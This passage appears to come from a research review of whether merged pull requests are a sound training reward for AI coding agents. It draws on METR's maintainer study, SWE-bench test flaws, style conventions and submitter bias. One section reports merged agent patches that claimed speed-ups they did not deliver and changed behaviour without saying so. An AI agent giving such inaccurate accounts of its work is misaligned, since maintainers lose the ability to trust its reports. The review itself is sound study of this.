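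Nachuma and Zibran (2026), in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, fitted logistic regressions to the decided pull requests in this subset, with a term for each agent. Larger changes were less likely to be merged, as in most of the human studies. Changing test files had no independent association with merging, which also matches the earlier results. The number of commits had none either once the model included reviews and branch stability. Force pushes, which overwrite a branch's history and can make a reviewer lose their place, were associated with fewer merges.

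The strongest correlate of a merge was having at least one review. Reviews and comments are different events, so this need not conflict with the seemingly opposite human result for comments. Dey and Mockus also found that general discussion went with fewer merges, while comments on specific lines went with more. An approval counts as a review, and many projects require one before merging, so part of the correlation may reflect that requirement. Nachuma and Zibran suggest that reviewers spend effort on changes that already look viable. In either case, requesting more reviews wouldn't necessarily make an agent's work more acceptable.

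They also read 60 pull requests, half of them merged. They judged that all 30 merged ones were accepted mainly because a reviewer gave concrete feedback and the agent acted on it. That can't be typical, because *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* found no feedback loop in most merged cases. The sample was partly hand-picked, which may explain the difference. Of the 30 unmerged pull requests, ten failed because of a disagreement about design, seven were incomplete, and two had incorrect code or failing CI. Code problems are a larger share here than in Gousios and colleagues' sample, but the numbers are too small to conclude that agents' pull requests fail for different reasons.

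Repositories seem to matter even more for agents than for people. Russo compared 10,623 agent pull requests with 36,102 human ones in the same 280 repositories. In a multilevel model that adjusted for the size of the change and several repository traits, differences between repositories accounted for 27% of the variation in rejection for agents and 13% for humans. These shares imply that a repository one standard deviation stricter than average roughly triples the odds of rejection for an agent's pull request and doubles them for a person's.

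Some of that gap may arise before anyone reviews the code, because the submitter sets a pull request's size, and repositories also differed more in the size of their agent pull requests than in the size of their human ones. Written policies can't explain much of the gap, since only seven of the 316 repositories Russo checked had a rule for agents' contributions in force when one arrived. The result also weakens Nachuma and Zibran's estimates somewhat. They allowed for similarity within a repository when calculating uncertainty, but their odds ratios still include differences between strict and lenient repositories.

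The time a pull request stays open is harder to interpret when an agent wrote the code. In the curated subset, 57.7% of merged pull requests were merged within six minutes of opening. With Codex especially, the operator may have read the code before opening the pull request, so one that was merged quickly could have had a long review or none.

### Sorting the predictors

Zhang and colleagues attribute 52% of the explained variation to developer features, 46% to pull request features and the rest to project features. Their developer features include the integrator's experience and whether the submitter also made the decision, which describe how the project handled the change. The table below regroups their 46 features by what each one describes. In this grouping, features that describe something other than the code change account for about 94% of the explained variation.

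That figure does not measure how much weight maintainers give to things other than code, because none of the 46 features measures whether the code is correct. The inputs don't directly distinguish a working patch from a broken one of the same size. If a reviewer finds a bug, asks about it and waits a week for an answer, the bug's effect is counted under comments and time open. The last column gives the results from Nachuma and Zibran and from Russo.

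| What the feature describes | Examples | Share of explained variation, human data | Agents' pull requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code | Lines, files, commits, tests, recent activity in the same files | 6.4%, of which commits are 4.5 points | Larger changes do worse; tests and commits have no clear effect of their own |
| The submitter | Core membership, earlier pull requests, age of account | 7.3% | The launching developer's role explains about a tenth of the differences in rejection between repositories |
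| The project | Age, popularity, team size, open pull requests | 1.2%, not counting each project's baseline | 27% of the variation in rejection lies between repositories |
| The process | Who decides, time open, comments, use of CI, description | 85.1% | Reviews go with merges, and force pushes with refusals |

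## How much does a merge say about whether the code is correct?

Measuring how well merges track correctness requires a second, independent check, usually a set of tests. But tests are also only a proxy for correctness. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng et al., 2026) calls a patch "plausible" if it passes a particular set of tests. A correct patch has to behave as intended on every input it is meant to handle, and tests cover only some of those inputs. When a maintainer's merge decision conflicts with the test results, either could be wrong.

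### METR's experiment with maintainers

The most direct comparison comes from a March 2026 study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR recruited four active maintainers to review 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 GitHub issues. Two of the maintainers were from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one was from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one was from pytest (a testing tool). The patches came from five models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. Judging by METR's counts for each model, 265 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests, and the other 31 were failures used for a side check.

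METR uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project, restored to its state at the time of the issue. The maintainers reviewed it on GitHub, as they would any pull request, and either accepted it or requested changes. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written the patch, which probably affected their decisions. In a survey in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 86.2% of respondents were willing to accept, without further explanation, a human's routine cleanup that had passed CI, but only 73.6% were willing if it was AI-generated. The blinding wasn't perfect, since AI code has recognizable patterns and a maintainer might remember the original fix.

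Unlike in a normal review, the maintainers had no test results or style checks to look at, because CI couldn't run on such old versions of the code. Instead, METR told them that the patches had passed an automated grader built from tests. It's hard to say how this affected the results, because a reviewer who hears that the tests pass might look less closely for bugs, or might hesitate to approve the patch without seeing the output.

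METR also asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, because nobody had prompted the agents to write any. This favored the agents. *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair* (2026) reports that code owners who review AI-written bug fixes strongly prefer fixes that come with a test that fails without the fix and passes with it.

Even so, the share of issues that a model solved was on average 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than under the tests, after adjusting for noise in the maintainers' decisions. The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so those differences may reflect the reviewer as much as the project.

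When maintainers requested changes, they gave a main reason:

- **Core functionality:** the patch didn't resolve the issue, or it had bugs.
- **Breaking other code:** the patch damaged something elsewhere in the project.
- **Code quality:** the patch was verbose, for example, or ignored the project's conventions.

Only the first two reasons are claims that the code doesn't work, and the mix of reasons changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more core failures among its passing patches. With Claude Opus 4, the acceptance rate barely rose, but many patches that would previously have failed the tests now had only quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved on quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models. If this pattern has continued, then as models improve, a refusal becomes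 weaker evidence that the code is broken.

### The 68% baseline

METR also slipped in 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged at the time. The maintainers accepted only about 68% of them. METR treats the shortfall as noise and divides every acceptance rate by this baseline:

adjusted rate = raw rate / 0.68

If maintainers accept a model's patches for 34% of the issues, its adjusted rate is 0.34/0.68, or 50%, which means they accept its patches half as often as they accept human patches that the project once merged. The adjustment doesn't change the test scores, because all the human patches pass the tests.

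Without the adjustment, the average gap between tests and maintainers is 34.9 points instead of 24.2. The two gaps are enough to recover the averages behind them. If *t* is the share of issues solved according to the tests and *m* is the raw share according to the maintainers, then

*t* − *m* = 34.9 and *t* − *m*/0.68 = 24.2,

which gives *m* ≈ 23% and *t* ≈ 58%. So maintainers accepted roughly 40% of the AI patches that had passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human ones.

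Dividing by 0.68 corrects for good patches that maintainers turned down, but not for bad patches that they accepted. Suppose they accept 68% of mergeable patches and 10% of unmergeable ones, and let *q* be the share of issues for which the model wrote a mergeable patch. A raw rate of 34% then means 0.34 = 0.68*q* + 0.10(1 − *q*), so *q* is about 41%, whereas dividing by 0.68 gives 50%.

The baseline is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 80%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. But even a baseline of 54% would raise the maintainers' average only to about 42%, well below the tests' 58%, so the adjustment is unlikely to have created the gap.

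The experiment doesn't show that a merge decision repeated on the same code would come out the same way 68% of the time. The second review took place years later, without CI, probably with a different reviewer and perhaps under stricter standards. All 47 patches had been merged the first time, so the experiment also doesn't measure how often a second reviewer would accept a patch that the first had refused.

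In a real project, the author would revise the patch after a request for changes, and most of these patches would probably have been merged. On average, the maintainers rated the human patches as 90% of the way to being mergeable. The merge label records the outcome after any revisions, so it is probably a more repeatable reward signal than approval at first review.

Small finishing touches don't explain the whole gap between test results and maintainers' judgments, though. METR repeated the analysis with a lower threshold, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met that threshold, but the models' scores were still roughly half their test scores.

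METR cautions that each agent had one attempt and no chance to respond to feedback, which human developers normally get, and thinks that better prompting might fix many of the problems. The study covers part of one benchmark, with one setup for running the agents. Its newest model is from September 2025, and models have improved a lot since. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so the 40% figure is probably out of date. METR found some sign that acceptance was rising more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when it looked only at the leading model of each period.

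### Do maintainers turn down poor code?

METR's maintainers often objected to code quality, but Lenarduzzi, Nikkola and colleagues (2021) concluded in *Does code quality affect pull request acceptance?* that the flaws detected by PMD, a static analyser, don't affect acceptance at all. PMD checks code against a list of rules without running it, and it found 4.7 million violations of 253 rules in 36,344 pull requests to 28 Java projects. The team trained eight kinds of classifier to predict acceptance from the number of violations of each rule, and each had an average AUC between 0.50 and 0.51, about the same as guessing. They also read 3,634 of the pull requests and found none that a maintainer had rejected for quality reasons.

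Their own data don't support a claim that strong. Across all the projects, maintainers accepted 48% of the pull requests with violations and 61% of those without. Lenarduzzi and colleagues conclude that violations and acceptance are independent, citing a chi-squared result of 0.12. But their table gives 0.12 as the phi coefficient, which measures how strongly two yes-or-no variables are correlated. That correlation is weak, but with this many pull requests it is far too large to be chance. It still doesn't show that maintainers care about PMD's rules, because large changes have more room for violations and are harder to get merged, and projects differ both in how many violations they attract and in how much they accept.

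The acceptance labels are also doubtful. Spring Boot, Spring Framework, Netty and Hibernate have acceptance rates between 8% and 16%, and together they account for nearly 60% of all the rejections in the data. Rates that low suggest that maintainers merged many of the "rejected" pull requests by hand. Lenarduzzi and colleagues admit that their method can miss such merges. Mislabeling them would move any predictor's AUC toward 0.5.

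A bigger problem is what PMD measures. Two-thirds of the violations come from five rules about calling methods through other objects, variables and arguments that could be marked as constant, and comments that are missing or too long. A maintainer could ignore all of these and still care a lot about readable, working code. Thirty-six of the pull requests the team read were attempts to clean up warnings from static analysers, and maintainers rejected 20 of them, often replying that the fix was unnecessary or cosmetic. So the study is poor evidence that maintainers are indifferent to quality, though it is decent evidence that they don't care about PMD's default rules.

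The manual reading is also inconclusive, because the team counted a rejection as quality-related only if its message mentioned quality, and maintainers often give no reason. When Gousios and colleagues read unmerged pull requests, they did find some that were rejected because of problems in the code itself.

Newer studies of agents find something similar with other tools. In *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026), projects merged 73.5% of the agents' refactorings, many of which introduced new warnings from the analyser Pylint, often while removing old ones. Some merged changes also introduced warnings from Bandit, a security checker, with no visible discussion of security. Security warnings are harder to dismiss as matters of taste, although such tools raise many false alarms. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) ran another analyser, SonarQube, on the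 code before and after 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents. Because the study had no rejected fixes for comparison, it can show which problems get through review but not whether review keeps any out.

### When tests fail good code

So far we have judged maintainers' decisions by test results, but tests can also reject good code. SWE-bench's tests come from the pull request that originally fixed the issue. Their author wrote them to check that fix, so other valid solutions may fail them.

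OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them, mostly of two kinds:

- **Narrow tests (35.5%)** insist on details of one implementation. One issue asks for a tool that draws diagrams of Python code to read type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the issue never mentions, so a working patch that uses another name fails before the tests have checked anything it does.
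- **Wide tests (18.8%)** check for things that the description leaves out. In one case from the mathematics library SymPy, the original pull request fixed three issues. The benchmark describes only one of them but tests for all three.

OpenAI deliberately chose hard problems for the audit, so 59.4% isn't the rate for the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, and some unaudited problems may be flawed too. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, had two AI models judge every task in SWE-bench Verified, and both flagged the tests for 23% of the tasks as too strict. In one of their examples, the issue is a request to stop a Django date field from crashing when it receives an enormous year. The test requires the exact output "0-0-0", but returning the submitted values, as the field already does for other invalid dates, would also stop the crash.

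Aggarwal and Hu then loosened the strict tests and reran 2,186 patches that had failed them. This time, 61% passed. That is an upper bound on the share that were correct, because a looser test can let a wrong patch through. When they applied the same loosening to tests that neither model had flagged, 29% of the patches that had failed those tests passed.

SWE-Bench Pro, the successor benchmark, has the same problem. In OpenAI's audit, an AI-assisted review judged 27.4% of its 731 public tasks broken and human engineers judged 34.1% broken, though some of these had tests that were too weak rather than too strict. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark, which it had made only months earlier.

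A merge is evidence that the original fix was acceptable, but it is little evidence that the accompanying tests are fair to other fixes. Epoch AI, a research group, had earlier estimated that only 5% to 10% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified were flawed, partly because maintainers had merged the fix for every issue in it.

METR's 24-point gap depends on its assumption that maintainers would refuse any patch that failed the tests. METR based this on its side check of 31 failed patches, which found that the tests had wrongly rejected valid work on one issue out of 27. METR didn't choose those patches at random, and one in 27 is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as 18%, so the gap may be somewhat too large. The estimate that maintainers accepted about 40% of passing patches doesn't depend on the assumption.

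In training, a strict test can give the agent no reward for good work. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes a training example in which a program's help text left out one of its options. An AI judge added the option to the printed text and confirmed that it appeared. The reward was still zero because the only relevant test expected the function to return the text instead of printing it. A maintainer would have had no obvious reason to refuse that fix.

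### Errors that only one check catches

Merge decisions and test results overlap, because maintainers usually see the CI results before they decide. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* found that each additional failed check was associated with about 15% lower odds of a merge for agents' pull requests. At that rate, the odds with five failed checks would be less than half the odds with none. If no existing test covers an error, the maintainer has to find it by reading the code.

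Reviewers can miss a lot when they merge a pull request. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) took 30 merged pull requests in which an agent had tried to make code faster, and ran the code before and after each change. Eighteen delivered the improvement, three fell short of what the agent had claimed, and nine brought no significant gain or made the code slower. The team also generated new tests for the changed lines, which exposed a change in behavior that the description didn't mention in 14 of the 30 cases. In ten of those 14, the new code failed or gave a different result on inputs it was supposed to handle.

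One of the merged changes sped up a search through a list of keys, but the search could no longer find a key if somebody had added the keys in descending order. Another changed a permission check so that a failed condition on a child role could block access that the parent role had granted. A reviewer might have found either problem by reading the code, but running it on the right input reveals the problem at once. The first project later fixed its search bug, but fixes and reverts identify bad merges only when somebody notices the damage.

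The tests that came with these changes were little help. In 17 of the 28 cases where Qi and colleagues could run the tests on the old code, the tests passed there too, so they couldn't have shown that the change achieved anything. In four cases, the tests failed on the merged code. These 30 changes don't give an error rate for merges in general, because speed is unusually hard to judge by reading code and the team chose changes that included tests and that it could run.

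Maintainers can also object to things that no test covers. The tests in SWE-bench are often weak as well as strict. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) used AI to write additional tests for SWE-bench Verified. The new tests rejected 19.78% of the 11,041 patches that had passed the original ones. In one task, the code had to pass a database password to a program that accepts only text. The original test used a text password, so 25 patches passed even though they would fail on a password stored as a number. Some of the rejected patches may have been fine, since, as Wu and colleagues point out, added tests can also rule out valid alternatives.

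METR's maintainers turned down about 60% of the passing patches they saw, three times the share that Yu and colleagues' tests rejected. The two studies used different patches, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that many of the maintainers' objections were to code that would pass even stricter tests. Some of those objections were probably about quality, while others probably reflected noise or taste, since the same maintainers also turned down a third of the human patches.

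Neither a merge label nor a test result can separate these cases, so the AI company Cognition uses two kinds of check in its benchmark FrontierCode. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, each patch is graded on hidden tests and a maintainer's list of criteria, which covers correct behavior, damage to existing features, clean builds and the project's conventions. A patch that works but doesn't belong in the project can lose points for that reason alone.

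## How much of the decision concerns the project's own style and scope?

A maintainer who rejects working code often has a reason that applies only to that project. METR's maintainers, for instance, rejected some patches because they ignored project conventions. Such an objection teaches an agent something different from an objection to a bug, but both produce a label of 0.

A defect counts against a change in any project. One of the merged changes that Qi and colleagues tested was a speed-up that broke a key search, and any maintainer would have had grounds to refuse it.

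Breaking a convention counts against a pull request only in projects that follow that convention. Conventions cover things like naming, code structure, test placement and commit format. Zou, Xuan and colleagues (2019), in *How does code style inconsistency affect pull request integration?*, cite pull request 3512 to Rubinius, an implementation of the Ruby language, in which the reviewer asked the contributor to avoid single-letter variable names, which are common in Go.

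A newcomer can learn some conventions only from the rest of the code. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, describes an agent's pull request to Arize AI's Phoenix project. The agent had edited some documentation, and the reviewer replied that "the more common pattern" was to use a different function, which already existed in a file the agent hadn't touched. Farrag found that 6.5% of 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests named existing code outside the change. That is probably an underestimate, because the automatic matching misses many references. Such comments were more common in larger repositories, and human pull requests showed a similar pattern.

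A project may also reject a change because it doesn't want it, however well it works. Among the unmerged pull requests that Gousios and colleagues read, this reason was slightly more common than a faulty implementation.

A pull request can also include unwanted changes alongside the wanted one. There is only weak evidence that agents are worse about this than people. In Russo's comparison within the same repositories, agents' and people's pull requests both changed a median of three files, and agents' touched only slightly more lines and top-level directories.

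### Does accepted code look more like the project?

Hellendoorn, Devanbu and Bacchelli (2015), in *Will they like this?*, used language models to measure how closely a contribution resembles the project's existing code. A model trained on a project's code gives a probability to each token (a word or symbol) based on the tokens before it. Cross-entropy is the model's average surprise per token, measured in bits:

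*H* = −(1/*N*) Σ log₂ *p*(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)

A token adds one bit to the sum if the model gave it a 50% probability, and three bits if the model gave it 12.5%. Code with low cross-entropy is easy for the model to predict, so it probably resembles the project's existing code.

Rejected contributions were significantly less similar to the project than accepted ones. Less similar contributions were also more likely to get a thorough review, and more experienced contributors wrote code closer to the project's style.

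I would be wary of reading this as a pure effect of style, and so should a trainer.

Cross-entropy also rises when a change uses vocabulary new to the project, as an unwanted feature might. Buggy code tends to be less predictable than the corrected version. Newcomers' code was also less typical of the project, so some of the gap could reflect how much maintainers trusted the contributor.

### Style and acceptance in Java projects

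Zou and colleagues measured style more directly, in 50,092 closed pull requests to 117 Java projects. They checked each changed file, before and after the change, against 37 style rules on matters such as indentation, line length, naming and comments. A pull request counted as inconsistent on a rule if a file went from obeying the rule to breaking it, or the reverse. A file that broke the rule both before and after counted as consistent, so the measure compares a change with the code around it. Half of the pull requests were inconsistent on at most one rule.

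Zou and colleagues first corrected the labels, because about a quarter of the pull requests that GitHub showed as unmerged had actually gone into the code. They then modeled merging using style inconsistency, eight other features, and a separate baseline for each project. An increase of one standard deviation in inconsistency multiplied the odds of a merge by about 0.76, which would lower the chance from the overall rate of 82% to about 78%. Adding inconsistency to the model explained about two more percentage points of the variation in merging and about four more in the time to close. The team calls both effects small. The rules on tabs and line length mattered most for merging.

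Even these small effects may be overestimates, because bigger changes tend to be more inconsistent and the method attributes to style any effect that style shares with size. On the other hand, the measure is crude. A change that adds fifty overlong lines to a file that already has one counts as consistent, while a change that removes the only overlong line counts as inconsistent. The rules also barely cover structure or the reuse of existing functions, which may matter more to maintainers than the use of tabs.

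Maintainers pay attention to conventions, even though the effect on merging is small. *Learning Natural Coding Conventions* (2014) found feedback about them in roughly a third of code reviews. For Claude Code's pull requests, *On the Use of Agentic Coding* reports rates of 23.4% for style revisions and 27.1% for refactoring. Maintainers probably ask for a correction and then merge the result. In that case, the objection shows up in the review comments and the delay, but the label is still 1.

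### One patch, two projects

Differences in style conventions cause trouble when a trainer pools labels from many projects. Andlytics, one of the projects that Zou and colleagues quote, asks contributors to indent with tabs, while the Java style guides from Google and Oracle call for spaces. A change indented with tabs would fit Andlytics' conventions but violate those of a project that follows either guide, so the probability of a merge depends on both the patch and the repository.

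Suppose project A keeps its tests beside the code, and project B keeps them in a separate directory. Both receive the same number of pull requests, all correct, and in each project half of them use each layout. The merge rates below are invented, and they exaggerate the style effects found in real data to make the problem easy to see.

| Test layout | Merged in A | Merged in B | Merged overall |
|---|---|---|---|
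| Beside the code | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Separate directory | 30% | 90% | 60% |

A reward model that is given the patch but not the repository learns that both layouts have a 60% chance of being merged. This estimate is wrong in all four cases and gives the agent no reason to prefer either layout. An agent that follows each project's convention gets 90% of its work merged, compared with 60% for one that picks a layout at random.

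If A supplies 80% of the training data, the overall merge rates become 78% for tests beside the code and 42% for tests in a separate directory. The agent then learns to follow A's convention everywhere and puts tests beside the code in B too, where only 30% of its work is merged.

Real contributors mostly follow the local convention, which hides the problem. If 90% of contributors to each of the two equally large projects in the earlier example use its preferred layout, nine in ten patches with tests beside the code come from A. The overall merge rate for those patches is then 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30% = 84%, and it is the same for the other layout. The reward model looks accurate on past data because the layout usually indicates which project a patch came from. But if the agent sends B a patch with tests beside the code, the model still predicts an 84% chance of merging, when the real chance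 is 30%.

Projects differ in strictness as well as in conventions. In Zou and colleagues' model, the measured features explained 17% of the variation in merging, and adding each project's baseline raised this to 31%. Strictness matters less in GRPO, which compares attempts at the same issue in the same repository. If a strict project lowers every attempt's score by the same amount, subtracting the group's average removes the effect. The effect of a convention remains after the subtraction because it changes which attempt scores highest.

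*On the Use of Agentic Coding* attributes agents' style problems to training on codebases with conflicting conventions, which leaves agents unable to infer a project's patterns from limited context. The two-project example shows how that could happen, but the high revision rates alone don't establish the cause.

### Can an agent learn the local rules?

Showing an agent a repository's current files may not be enough to teach it the project's conventions. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning to Commit* that these files show the project's current state but not how its developers usually change it. Their agent builds a memory of those patterns of change from the commit history. They tested it on later merged pull requests that it couldn't have seen while building the memory, and scored correctness, style, reuse of the project's own functions and whether it edited plausible places.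 The memory improved the scores for fit with the project. The experiments used one expert-maintained repository with a rich history, so a young or untidy project might offer much less to learn from.

*Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RepoNorm, a system that looks for a repository's written and unwritten rules before the agent has a task. RepoNorm checks each rule and the conditions under which it applies against evidence in the repository, and consults the Git history when needed. On 121 tasks, all three models tested scored higher on the benchmark's measures of norms with RepoNorm than with automatically generated documentation.

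The share of tasks with working code also rose by 5.79 to 9.09 percentage points compared with giving the agent no such help. That is only seven to eleven more tasks per model, and the differences weren't statistically significant. The case for RepoNorm rests on agents following more of the rules, because there is little evidence yet that it makes their code work more often.

Projects can also write their rules down in a context file such as AGENTS.md, which an agent reads before it starts. Russo found one in force in 169 of 316 repositories. Evidence on their effects is mixed. *Agentic Agile-V* (2026) summarizes one study in which AGENTS.md was associated with shorter running times and less output, and another in which context files could reduce task success and raise costs by imposing unnecessary requirements. Farrag reviews research in which adding a context file raised the merge rate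 in some projects and lowered it in others. A file's effect depends on its contents, and functional tests are a poor way to judge a file meant to make code fit the project.

### Benchmarks of mergeable code

FrontierCode is the most direct attempt to measure that fit, combining hidden tests with maintainers' own criteria. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 repositories, written by more than 20 maintainers who each spent over 40 hours per task. The agent receives a short description and the project's guidelines for testing, formatting and style.

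Maintainers divide their criteria into blockers, which would stop them from merging, and non-blockers, which only affect the score. Failing any blocker gives a score of zero. Correctness is a blocker, and limits on scope can be too, such as limits on which files the agent changes, how many lines it adds, or whether it can make changes outside a particular function. Style and readability are usually non-blockers, consistent with the small effect Zou and colleagues found.

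One task shows how breaking a project's convention can also become a correctness problem. The agent has to create a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it for every warning in a C++ project. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the new function and the rest straight to the standard error stream. The output is identical, so an ordinary test would pass. But if somebody later changes where `LOG_WARNING()` sends its output, only the first line will go to the new destination. The maintainer treated this as a reason to block the merge.

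In June 2026, Opus 4.8 had the best score on the 100 hardest tasks, 34.3%. By October, LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results, listed 54.6 for Claude Opus 5.5 on the 100-task set in version 1.1. The benchmark changed between the two versions, so better models may not account for all of the rise. The score is also a weighted total, so 54.6 doesn't mean maintainers would merge 54.6% of the patches.

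Cognition sells its own coding agent, and its claim that maintainers would approve any patch that meets the criteria relies on the people who wrote those criteria. Still, the benchmark records which objection caused a patch to fail, information that a merge label leaves out.

### Noise or signal?

Whether conventions belong in the reward depends on what the trainer wants the agent to learn. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) treats them as noise. Its evaluator compares an agent's patch with a merged pull request and is instructed to accept different variable names, code organization and formatting, as well as extra features that nobody explicitly forbade. FrontierCode's scope checks might reject those extra features.

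Treating style-based rejections as noise makes sense for a trainer who wants general problem-solving skill. A correct algorithm is still correct if the code is indented with tabs, but a label of 0 for the tabs treats the algorithm as a mistake. If conventions are unrelated to correctness in the training data, their effects average out, and the trainer mainly needs more labels. But if, for example, the projects with the strictest conventions also receive the hardest tasks, the model could learn to give low scores to good solutions to hard problems.

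The same objections are useful to a team that has to maintain the code. If a new function duplicates an existing one, the team has to fix the next bug in two places, and unfamiliar structure makes the code slower to read. An agent trained without those objections in its reward would write patches that work but that someone else has to clean up.

The two aims are compatible if the reward depends on the repository and the agent can read that repository. The agent can then learn to check how a project names things and where it puts its tests, and to follow those conventions. That skill carries over to projects with different conventions. Training on pooled merge labels can teach it only if the trainer keeps each example linked to its repository.

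## How much depends on who submitted the change?

Even within one repository, the same patch may be more likely to be merged if the maintainers know the person who submitted it. GitHub shows the submitter's name on every pull request and links to their past work. A maintainer might reasonably treat a good record as a sign that the code works, but might also unfairly distrust a stranger because of their name. Either judgment can change the merge label even when the code is identical.

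### Reputation and social ties

Tsay, Dabbish and Herbsleb (2014), in *Influence of Social and Technical Factors for Evaluating Contribution in GitHub*, analyzed 659,501 closed pull requests to 12,482 projects. Their regression adjusted for the size of the change, the number of comments, and the project's age, team size and popularity. The table shows their odds ratios for the submitter's standing and, for comparison, the ratio for including tests.

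| Feature | Odds ratio for a merge |
|---|---|
| Submitter follows the person who closed the pull request | 2.87 |
| Submitter can write directly to the project's code | 1.64 |
| Submitter was more active in the project beforehand (per standard deviation) | 1.36 |
| Submitter has more followers (per standard deviation) | 1.18 |
| Change includes tests | 1.17 |

Projects merged 72% of these pull requests. Starting from that rate, the odds ratio of 2.87 for clicking "follow" would raise the chance of a merge to about 88%.

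I doubt the real effect is that large. The ratio rose from 1.46 to 3.64 when Tsay and colleagues added the submitter's follower count and write access to the model, so it depends heavily on what else is in the model. They also don't list following among the measures settled before the decision, so some contributors may have followed a maintainer because the maintainer had merged their work.

*Relationship between Geographical Location and Evaluation of Developer Contributions in GitHub* (Rastogi, Nagappan et al., 2018) counted only follows that came before the pull request, and left out pull requests that submitters had merged or closed themselves. It found an odds ratio of about 1.12 for following and no clear effect for write access. Its projects were busier, so the timing of follows may not explain the whole difference. *A Preliminary Analysis on the Effects of Propensity to Trust* (2017)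 also cites earlier research in which maintainers treated outsiders and core members equally. A submitter's earlier work in the project is a better-supported predictor because the merge decision can't have caused it, but its effect is moderate.

### When is reputation fair evidence?

A developer's record is some evidence about the quality of their next change. *On Relating Technical, Social Factors, and the Introduction of Bugs* (Falcão, Barbosa and colleagues, 2018) studied eight projects and 6,537 bug reports. Developers with a history of buggy commits tended to introduce more bugs, while those with more social influence introduced fewer. Technical factors distinguished buggy commits from clean ones better than social factors did, so a maintainer who relies on a developer's standing is using real but weaker evidence.

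Maintainers also have a good reason to prefer a regular contributor's patch to an identical one from a stranger. If the new code breaks in six months, the regular contributor will probably still be around to fix it, while the stranger may not be.

Maintainers sometimes favor newcomers. Tsay and colleagues describe earlier research in which maintainers weighed the effort of fixing a contribution against the benefit of recruiting a new member. A maintainer might therefore merge a mediocre first patch to encourage its author. This is reasonable, since *On the impact of pull request decisions on future contributions* found that people whose work was refused were less likely to send more. But an agent trained on that merge as a reward label would learn that the mediocre patch was good.

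Relying on a developer's reputation is harder to defend when the maintainer could easily have checked the work instead. Tsay and colleagues suggest that maintainers may assume a familiar developer has already run the tests and followed the project's style. Trusted developers may therefore get more merges both because their code is better and because reviewers who skip those checks miss some of its flaws.

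### Gender, country and perceived race

Unlike a record of past work, a submitter's gender, nationality or race isn't evidence about the code. If maintainers respond to these traits, the label includes a bias that trainers wouldn't want.

In *Gender differences and bias in open source*, Terrell, Kofink and colleagues (2017) identified the gender of GitHub users by matching their accounts to profiles on Google+, a former social network where people stated their gender. Projects had merged 78.7% of women's pull requests and 74.6% of men's. Pull requests that were still open counted as unmerged. Women's changes were larger by most measures, so smaller changes don't explain their higher merge rate.

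The team then compared people whose GitHub name and picture revealed their gender with people whose profiles were neutral. Among insiders, women's acceptance rates were similar either way. Among outsiders, acceptance rates were lower for people with identifiable profiles than for those with neutral ones, by 12.0% for women and 3.8% for men.

This may not be an effect of revealing one's gender, because nobody in the study switched profiles. People who upload a photo may differ in many other ways from people who keep GitHub's automatic image, and the lower rate for identifiable men suggests that they do. When Terrell and colleagues compared only pull requests with similar characteristics, men's acceptance rate was 1.2% higher than women's among identifiable outsiders, and the rates did not differ significantly among neutral profiles. They had to loosen the matching to keep enough neutral profiles,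 and they say their data don't prove bias.

Rastogi and colleagues compared the odds of a merge by submitter's country in 70,740 pull requests from 17 countries. They adjusted for project and change characteristics and for the submitter's experience and past success. Relative to submitters in the United States, those in Switzerland had the highest odds (odds ratio 1.46) and those in China the lowest (0.68). The odds were also 1.2 times as high when the submitter and the integrator lived in the same country.

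These odds ratios again make the differences look large, and Rastogi and colleagues misread 1.46 as 146 accepted Swiss pull requests for every 100 accepted American ones. Their fit statistics imply that projects merged about 88% of the pull requests overall. Applied to that baseline, the odds ratios give merge rates of about 91% for Swiss developers, 83% for Chinese developers, and 90% for same-country pairs. A shared employer is probably the main confounder for the same-country result, because two developers in one country are more likely to be colleagues, and colleagues can agree on a change before anyone opens a pull request.

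Nadri, Rodríguez-Pérez and Nagappan (2021), in *On the Relationship Between the Developer's Perceptible Race and Ethnicity*, used software to infer what race a reviewer might perceive from a submitter's name. They modeled about 1.4 million pull requests, leaving out self-merges and adjusting for experience, past success, continent and the size of the change. The odds of a merge were 10% lower for names classified as Asian or Pacific Islander than for names classified as white, and 6% lower for names classified as Hispanic. Projects merged 82.6% of the pull requests from submitters with names classified as white, so these lower odds correspond to a drop of one or two percentage points in the merge rate. Too few submitters had names classified as Black for a reliable estimate.

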